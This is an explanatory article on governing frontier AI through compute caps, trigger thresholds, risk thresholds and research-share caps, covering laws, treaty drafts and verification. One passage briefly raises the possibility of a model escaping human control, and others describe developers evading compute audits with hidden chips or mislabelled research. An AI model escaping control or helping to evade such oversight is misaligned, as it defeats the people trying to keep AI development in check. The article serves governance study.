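# Fixed compute limits and probabilistic risk estimates in governing frontier AI

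## What fixed limits and risk estimates are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies build them. Governments and the companies themselves can restrain this work in two broad ways. A fixed limit, or cap, sets a maximum on something countable, such as the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and applies regardless of what anyone believes about the danger. The other approach relies on risk estimates. Experts judge how likely a serious harm is and how severe it would be, and the developer may go ahead only while that judgment stays below a stated level. Road speed limits are an example of the first approach. Aviation regulators use the second when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum,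 an association of AI developers, mentions this precedent.

### From compute to harm

Compute means the chips and processing work that go into training and running AI models. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the speed at which hardware performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40 percent of capacity, would together deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. They would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American law.

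Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge and varied body of data, mostly text. A common approximation is that pretraining takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of one. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on fifteen trillion tokens of text, would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can calculate this before the run begins, which is partly why compute appeals to regulators.

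In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks, and training rewards the outputs that score well. Suppose this stage adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pretraining run. Unless the law specifies what to count, a developer could honestly report either 9 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the same model.

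Inference is the computation a trained model does to answer a request. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but across hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. Inference can also make a model more capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how repeated attempts and longer chains of reasoning improve a model's results without retraining.

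Compute therefore affects capability through training, and capability can lead to harm through use, but some of these links are more predictable than others. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error smoothly and predictably. Capability, the power to complete real tasks, is less predictable. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers, though for many tasks a nearly correct answer has no value anyway. Whether capability leads to harm also depends on factors that training does not settle, including who has access to the model, what tools they connect to it and how well its safeguards work.

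Each kind of rule acts at a different point on this chain. A cap on training compute acts at the start, before the model exists. A research-share cap also acts on compute, by limiting the fraction that a developer may use for frontier research and development. A limit on pretraining loss, the prediction error just mentioned, acts once the first stage of training has produced something to measure. Capability tests also require a model to test. A risk estimate comes last and has to account for the whole chain, including users and safeguards. Rules that act later are closer to the harm itself but harder for an outsider to check.

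### One model under four rules

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" for several different things. The imagined model helps to separate them.

A trigger threshold is a level that, once crossed, brings duties such as reporting or testing but does not forbid the activity. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets one at 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The imagined model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, so its developer may train and sell it but must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. If the law counted only pretraining, the developer would have no duties under this threshold.

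If the legislature had made the same 10^26 FLOP a cap, the developer would have had to end reinforcement learning after 1 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of what it had planned. The regulator would not have needed to find out what the model could do, and reassuring test results would not have exempted the developer.

A capability threshold is a level of demonstrated ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. For example, the threshold might be expert-level help in making a biological weapon. If evaluators find that a model falls short of that level, the developer may proceed with its ordinary safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 166 experts, distinguishes capability thresholds from "red lines", which are abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A red line is an outright prohibition, like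 a compute cap, but showing that a model has crossed it requires testing, and tests can miss such abilities.

A risk threshold is the greatest estimated risk that a regulator or developer will accept. It specifies a severity and a probability. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can supply the severity: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In a hypothetical case, the highest acceptable chance of such an incident is 0.1 percent a year. (A risk threshold stated per unit of time, like this one, is called a risk ceiling.) A developer plans to offer a model to 100 million people, with tools for writing and running code, and analysts estimate the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, mainly from cyberattacks. This exceeds the threshold, so the release may not go ahead. If the developer sells only to customers it has vetted, the estimate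 falls to 0.05 percent and the release is allowed. The model is the same in both cases, and the other three rules would treat both releases alike.

So the trigger requires a report, the cap forbids the full training run, the capability threshold allows release, and the risk threshold allows release only to a smaller group of users. By contrast, a model trained with better methods might need only 4 × 10^25 FLOP and still give expert-level help with a weapon. It would fall below both the trigger and the cap but fail the capability test. The Frontier Model Forum raises this possibility and the opposite one, that evaluators spend their time on large models that turn out to be harmless. It considers capability thresholds a workable compromise while risk estimates remain unreliable, and found that these thresholds are the most common kind in developers' own safety frameworks.

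### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, requiring developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The European Union's AI Act bases its legal test on capability and uses compute as a shortcut. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model that passes 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and a model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the same class.

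The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted in September. A voluntary federal scheme for frontier models exists, but it lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Three states have passed their own laws. California's act requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed the third law in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in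 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a close match for the other two. All three laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Instrument | Trigger (training compute) | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Ansari |
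| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked | Ansari |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 1, 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Digital Policy Alert |

Every figure in the table is a trigger, and none of these instruments forbids a training run because of its size. SB 53 doesn't contain a risk threshold either. It defines how severe a catastrophe must be but gives no maximum probability, and it leaves large developers to choose their own capability thresholds. A trigger can also cover more models over time even if its number doesn't change. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200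 by 2030. Lawmakers expected such changes, so California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the European Commission can amend its figure.

Much of the published criticism of compute thresholds concerns triggers and does not automatically apply to caps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, and such a filter fails when it selects the wrong models. A cap, such as those proposed for treaties, is meant to prevent the largest training runs, not to sort safe models from dangerous ones. Some objections apply to both. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, and a cap comes close to using it that way. Defenders of caps can reply that a cap limits the training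 compute of all systems without assessing the risk of any particular one. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how dangerous systems trained under the cap could be, which is a separate question from how well a trigger sorts models.

A single law can contain both a trigger and a cap. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill of December 2026 that would be triggered when a developer spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. The bill would then cap the share of compute that the developer may use for such research.

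### What it means to bound risk reliably

The central question is which kind of rule is reliable, and under what conditions. A rule bounds risk reliably if following it keeps the danger below a chosen level even when the rule-maker's beliefs are wrong. "Danger" here means the real probability of a harm of stated severity, not anyone's estimate of it. No rule holds under every possible error, so anyone who claims a rule is reliable has to specify which errors it can withstand, and how large they can be.

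A trigger alone cannot pass this test, because a developer that files its reports and runs its safety evaluations has complied, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

Whether a risk threshold works depends on how far estimates can fall below the real risk. If estimates may be too low by a factor of up to k, a developer who complies with a threshold T can still create a real risk as high as k × T. The threshold therefore keeps risk within the chosen level, L, only if k × T ≤ L. If L is 0.1 percent a year and estimates can be ten times too low, T can be at most 0.01 percent a year, but setting T this way is difficult because k is itself a guess.

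A compute cap does not require a risk estimate for each new model, but whoever sets it still relies on a belief about the greatest danger anyone could create while staying within it. The cap works only if that danger is within the acceptable limit, and the danger grows as developers learn to get more from the same compute. A mistaken belief therefore does damage when legislators choose the cap, and again if they leave it unchanged while methods improve. Under a risk threshold, a mistaken belief can do damage at every decision, and the person making the estimate may well work for the company that wants to proceed.

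The test assumes compliance, but people may not follow a rule that nobody can verify. It also ignores the downsides of a limit. A cap of zero would pass easily, but it would end the benefits of AI development along with the danger.

These questions became pressing in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement warning that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but does not call for an immediate one. It leaves open whether those tools should limit something countable or an estimated risk.

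## The case for capping training compute

The strictest way to limit training compute is to ban large training runs outright, and several researchers have drafted treaties that would do so. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the danger of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence until the risks are under control, which they think could take decades.

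### Why set a limit before anyone can locate the danger

The argument starts from the claim that, with present methods, dangerous capability takes a great deal of compute. Recent advances have come mainly from larger training runs, and a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues expect that other approaches to AI might need far less compute, and they concede that the agreement they propose would not hold if one succeeded.

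However, nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why scaling laws, the curves that developers fit to small experiments, can't answer this. Developers can use them to forecast a model's prediction error but not its abilities, and the curves hold only if algorithms and data stay fixed, while both are improving quickly.

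A mistake may also be irreversible. If a developer trains a model that can escape human control, the developer may discover this too late. Even with a less extreme model, limiting training is no longer enough once the model exists and could cause a catastrophe in use or automate much of AI research. Inspectors then also have to police what people run, which is far more invasive. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

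MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can, however, count the compute in advance. Testing the model after training misses any danger that the test's designers did not think of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that aviation regulators can draw on historical data and known ways for aircraft to fail, while AI evaluators have neither.

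MIRI therefore concludes that governments should set the limit low. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. If the cap is too low, the world can raise it later and recover most of the lost benefits, but it may not survive a cap that is too high. Because the second error is so much worse, the argument doesn't require a good estimate of where the danger begins.

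A cap does require some estimate of risk, because nobody knows where danger begins, and runs below the cap could be dangerous too. MIRI acknowledges that adopting its numbers would be a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. The best evidence for that gamble is that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. This is reassuring about those models as people have used them so far, but MIRI also considers current tests too weak to establish how capable they are.

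### How the limits would work

The MIRI draft first defines training compute as the total used in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not choose between two honest figures for the same model. It also counts calculations with less precise numbers in full, which prevents developers from using them to make a run look smaller.

The draft lets anyone train a model below 10^22 FLOP without permission and bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Between those limits, the developer's government must report the run in advance to an international technical body and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run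 if the model shows worrying abilities.

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with ten billion parameters on fifteen trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ban's limit. The trillion-parameter model imagined earlier would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 120 times the limit.

Models that already exist need a different rule because developers have published the parameters of many of them, and nobody can recall those copies. The draft lets people keep using old models of any size but bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. This is meant to stop developers from turning an existing model into a much stronger one.

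The last part would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can enter. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and register them. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. A companion article restricts research that would make training more efficient, since better methods would make the cap less effective.

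### How chip speed and total compute fit together

The limit on training is a total, in FLOP, while the limit on unregistered hardware is a speed, in FLOP/s. The total that hardware reaches depends on how long it runs. One H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. Sixteen running at 40 percent of capacity deliver 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years.

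Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 percent use and an 8-bit format in which the chip works twice as fast. Under either set of assumptions, someone with an unregistered cluster could reach the monitored band within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. The table repeats the 40 percent calculation for larger clusters and adds 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap proposed in this debate.

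| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A facility with 100,000 chips could break the 10^24 FLOP ban in one working day, so occasional inspections would not be enough there.

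### Where the numbers come from

MIRI's authors based their cap of 10^24 FLOP on existing models. It is slightly below the compute used to train several that were close to the frontier in 2025: about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost around a million dollars. The authors set the monitoring level at 10^22 because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and because models of that size had so far appeared harmless. The figure of 16 chips is a compromise between what is safe and what inspectors can find, and they suggest it might have to fall to eight. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, from an online version of the treaty that accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that 16 is already twice the number the book called clearly safe.

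MIRI claims a modest safety margin but does not quantify it. It describes 10^24 FLOP as below the level at which it expects danger with the algorithms of 2025, with some "breathing room" and a buffer against better algorithms. Measured against the three models above, the buffer is a factor of three to five. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years later, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously required 9 × 10^24, and the cap would allow models better than all three. The remaining margin would be the gap between such models and a dangerous one, which by MIRI's account nobody can measure.

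Other authors have reached very different numbers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also start the ban at 10^24 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on both training and operating AI, so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compiles the figures from the 2025 proposals, including *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues.

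| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring from | Ban on speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

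The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is uncertain. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists their 10^25 FLOP ceiling as a ban. But their text mentions that figure only as an example of a ceiling that brings closer scrutiny once a developer crosses it, which would make it a trigger.

The highest caps are a thousand times the lowest. At the price MIRI uses, a training run at the lowest cap would cost a million dollars and one at the highest would cost a billion. The hypothetical model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under the first three proposals, while the last two would allow it with a licence. The caps differ partly because the proposals are designed differently. *A Narrow Path* also limits speed, and a cluster running at the maximum allowed speed would take about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. MIRI wants to keep new models below the 2025 frontier as a precaution, whereas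 a cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves room for considerable growth.

Differences in design can't explain all of it, though. None of these authors derives a number from an acceptable level of risk, because that would require knowing how compute relates to danger, which they say nobody knows. Their shared argument therefore makes a much stronger case for having a low cap than for any particular number. Miotti's figure rose a thousandfold between 2023 and 2025, although his 2023 treaty says the thresholds will need to come down over time. If the danger point lay at 10^26 FLOP, the first three caps would bound the risk and the other two would fail.

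### Checking compliance

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: monitoring known chips, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips.

Monitoring known chips mostly requires access to them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would work inside declared facilities, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. Operators would declare what each chip was doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to confirm it. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than answering users' requests does, so slow cables can leave a facility able to run models but unable to train them. This method is becoming less effective. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, DeepMind researchers have trained models across connections about a hundred times slower than developers previously needed. If inspectors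 can't establish what a facility is doing, the draft requires its operator to switch the chips off, which doesn't depend on any new technology.

Chips could eventually help enforce a compute cap. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop after a set number of operations until an authority renewed its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a software version could be ready within a year, but a skilled attacker might forge licences. Tamper-proof counters built into the hardware would be more secure but are several years away. Even these could miss a large training run that a developer had split into many small ones, unless someone added up the operations across all of them.

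New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring these companies would work, and that governments could halt production if it didn't.

Hidden chips are the weak point in enforcing a compute cap. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. A facility with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Sales records help track chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips might remain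 unaccounted for.

A lower cap leaves more room for error about where danger begins, but it is harder to verify that everyone is obeying it. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to pick out, could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month, but would need 79 years to reach 10^27. MIRI acknowledges that a higher limit would be easier to monitor, but gave this little weight in choosing its own.

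The MIRI draft relies on national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find small clusters, and member states would offer the whistleblowers asylum. Countries can also request inspections of suspected sites, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours once the coalition's Executive Council approves one. The Council acts by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory and leave the other to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

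### Arbitrary numbers and harmless work

Critics can object that the limit is arbitrary. A run of 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP is not meaningfully safer than one of 1.01 × 10^24, and Scher and colleagues describe their own figures as guesses. They reply that arms control has long used such numbers because a figure leaves less to argue about than a description. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although nothing special happens at that yield. Scher and colleagues add that such precedents show that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will be effective.

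The reply answers the complaint that any exact line is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a particular line is low enough. Supporters of a 10^24 FLOP cap can point out that people have already used dozens of larger models without catastrophe. Much less experience supports a cap of 10^27, since only a handful of models have passed even 10^26.

A second objection is that a cap forbids harmless work. A large model for predicting protein structures or steering cars could exceed the limit without bringing superintelligence any closer. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value. To reduce that loss, its draft keeps existing models available, permits research on specific applications, and allows the technical body to grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

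These exceptions bring back the judgment that the cap was meant to avoid. Someone has to decide whether a proposed medical model is safe before it's trained, yet MIRI argued for counting compute on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do. Narrow training data may make the prediction easier, but an error would still matter. The versions of the treaty also differ on whether approval must be explicit. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run in the monitored band can't begin without written consent. Under Article IV of the version that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, the developer may proceed if the authority hasn't responded within 30 days, unless the authority gives notice that it needs longer.

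Exceptions can't answer the objection completely, because a cap also means giving up the benefits of better general-purpose models. Whether giving up those benefits is worthwhile depends on how likely catastrophe is without the cap. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent will probably accept the loss, while someone who puts it at one in a million will not. Deciding whether to adopt a cap therefore still requires a rough estimate of the overall risk.

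### Who could change the cap, and when it would end

Under the MIRI draft, tests on models from the monitored band would show whether developers were getting more capability from the same compute. The head of the technical body can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, where every member has a veto. The draft justifies the veto as protection against short-term pressure to relax the cap. But the veto also lets either the United States or China block a permanent reduction. Because the cap has to fall as methods improve, being able to lower it matters more than preventing increases.

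Miotti proposes that member states review the ban level at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. They reject capability tests as the main safeguard because tests miss unknown dangers, but they consider the tests good enough for adjusting a limit if the panel leaves a substantial margin.

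The conditions for lifting a cap are much vaguer than the caps themselves. Miotti's treaty would allow the cap to be lifted on "compelling evidence" that an international agency can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), expert consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Their agreement would stay in force until then, with no fixed end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

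In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how comparable treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. Finke also graded possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness scored high for tracking the real danger but medium for verifiability. A fixed time limit scored better for verifiability than for tracking danger, because anyone can check a date but the date has no connection to whether AI has become safe.

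Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This agreement would be easier to leave than the one MIRI drafted, which may make governments more willing to join. It also offers weaker protection, because the cap can expire while governments still disagree about the danger, whereas MIRI's would stay in place. Finke also warns that with any fixed end date, developers who expect the cap to end can spend the final years preparing to scale up as soon as it does.

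## The case for capping the share of compute spent on research

A cap on training runs leaves a developer free to use its other chips to search for better methods, so MIRI's treaty needs separate restrictions on research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, proposes a limit that covers this search as well. A company could use only a set fraction of its compute to make AI more capable, and would use the rest for customers, safety work and monitoring. The rule is meant to slow how fast models improve, and it sets no maximum model size.

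### Why advocates limit research as well as training

Software progress in AI comes from experiments, which researchers design and chips run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is research compute. If C falls to a quarter and L stays the same, progress slows to 0.25^0.45, or 54 percent, of its former speed. But AI agents now do some of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If L also fell to a quarter, progress would slow to 25 percent of its former speed. So a cap slows research more if it covers AI agents as well as experiments.

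Researchers disagree about how much of recent AI progress comes from compute. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half and raises the share due to compute, which a regulator can limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's "time horizon," the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result depends on the assumption that AI cannot keep accelerating its own software research without more compute, which many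 people who worry about automated research doubt.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) adds that if regulators delay only training runs, better methods pile up unused (an overhang), and rivals can steal them in the meantime.

A share cap would also disrupt customers less than a halt, because a company can move its chips from research to serving them. The AI Futures Project first expressed this idea as minimums. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to decide whether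 a project was really about safety. A company would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work if its competitors could read the results.

### From workload logs to a cap

By November the group had a more detailed scheme, which Dean and Larsen (2026) describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It starts with a log of every job a company's chips run. Each entry lists the type of chip, the time, the user and the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). For a research job, the company also records the code, the data and links to any AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange feeds into training.

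The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. "Capabilities" work includes anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Examples are experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running AI agents to help with any of these. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact boundary matters little, as long as work classed as harmless can't contribute much to capabilities.

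Because chips differ in computing power, the company must convert its GPU-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If a newer chip did the work of two and a half H100s, 1,000 hours on it would count as 2,500 H100-hours. Chips that are switched off, held as spares or not yet in service are counted separately as idle.

A public disclosure would follow, perhaps every two weeks, giving the share of compute in each category, the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If the draws are independent, a mislabelled project that uses 10 percent of the compute outside that category has a 96 percent chance of appearing. One that uses 1 percent has only a 26 percent chance, so a company could hide more by splitting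 the work into small projects.

An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. According to Lifland, this means checking that the company uses its known chips as it claims and, separately, that it has no hidden ones. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial filings or another channel where misreporting carries real liability.

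Once outsiders can trust the figures, a company or a government can set a cap. Dean and Larsen illustrate the effect with a hypothetical company that cuts capabilities research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent. The table also counts as capabilities work any customer exchanges that the company later trains on, which makes the totals slightly higher.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
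|---|---|---|
| All capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers. Safety and other non-capabilities research nearly triples, although it remains a small part of the total.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. A company might run research on outside chips or label capabilities work as something else, possibly without anyone deciding to lie. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under such pressure, but this is a projection for a proposed system. Its importance depends on what the 6 percent refers to. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15 percent could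 be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more research compute than the cap allows. If it means 6 percent of the reported research compute, the true share would be just under 16 percent.

### How much time a 15 percent cap might buy

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI does the research that produces better AI and each improvement helps produce the next, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The estimate assumes that the cap starts within weeks and that companies comply.

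A separate calculation in *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how a delay of this size could arise. It uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of AI progress, to compare a developer whose research compute stays constant with one that loses nine-tenths of it. The second developer progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the developer keeps its best model and continues to find methods that use its remaining compute more efficiently.

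In the post's model, the slowdown is approximately the size of the cut raised to a fixed power. If a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, that power is 0.78, since 10^0.78 ≈ 6. A fourfold cut, from 60 percent of compute to 15 percent, would then slow progress by 4^0.78, or about 2.9 times. The post's range implies a slowdown of 2.1 to 3.5 times. At about a third of the former speed, six months of research would take a year and a half, a delay of one year.

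The calculation depends on how fast software is improving now and how strongly that improvement depends on compute for experiments, and neither is known well. The modellers estimated the second by polling AI researchers. The post also holds compute constant after the cut, whereas companies keep adding chips.

### A fixed share of a growing total

Suppose a developer's total compute doubles every six months, and it uses 60 percent of its compute for research when a 15 percent cap takes effect. In the table, total compute is 100 units on that day.

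| Months after the cut | Total compute | Research at 15% | Research without the cap (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 60 |
| 6 | 200 | 30 | 120 |
| 12 | 400 | 60 | 240 |
| 18 | 800 | 120 | 480 |
| 24 | 1,600 | 240 | 960 |

After a year, the developer is again using 60 units for research, as much as before the cap, and after two years it is using four times as much. Research compute is still a quarter of what it would have been without the cap, but because the cap limits only the share, the amount can grow with total compute. The time needed to return to the pre-cap amount is the doubling time multiplied by log2(old share ÷ new share), which here is 6 × log2(4) = 12 months. If total compute doubled once a year, it would take two years.

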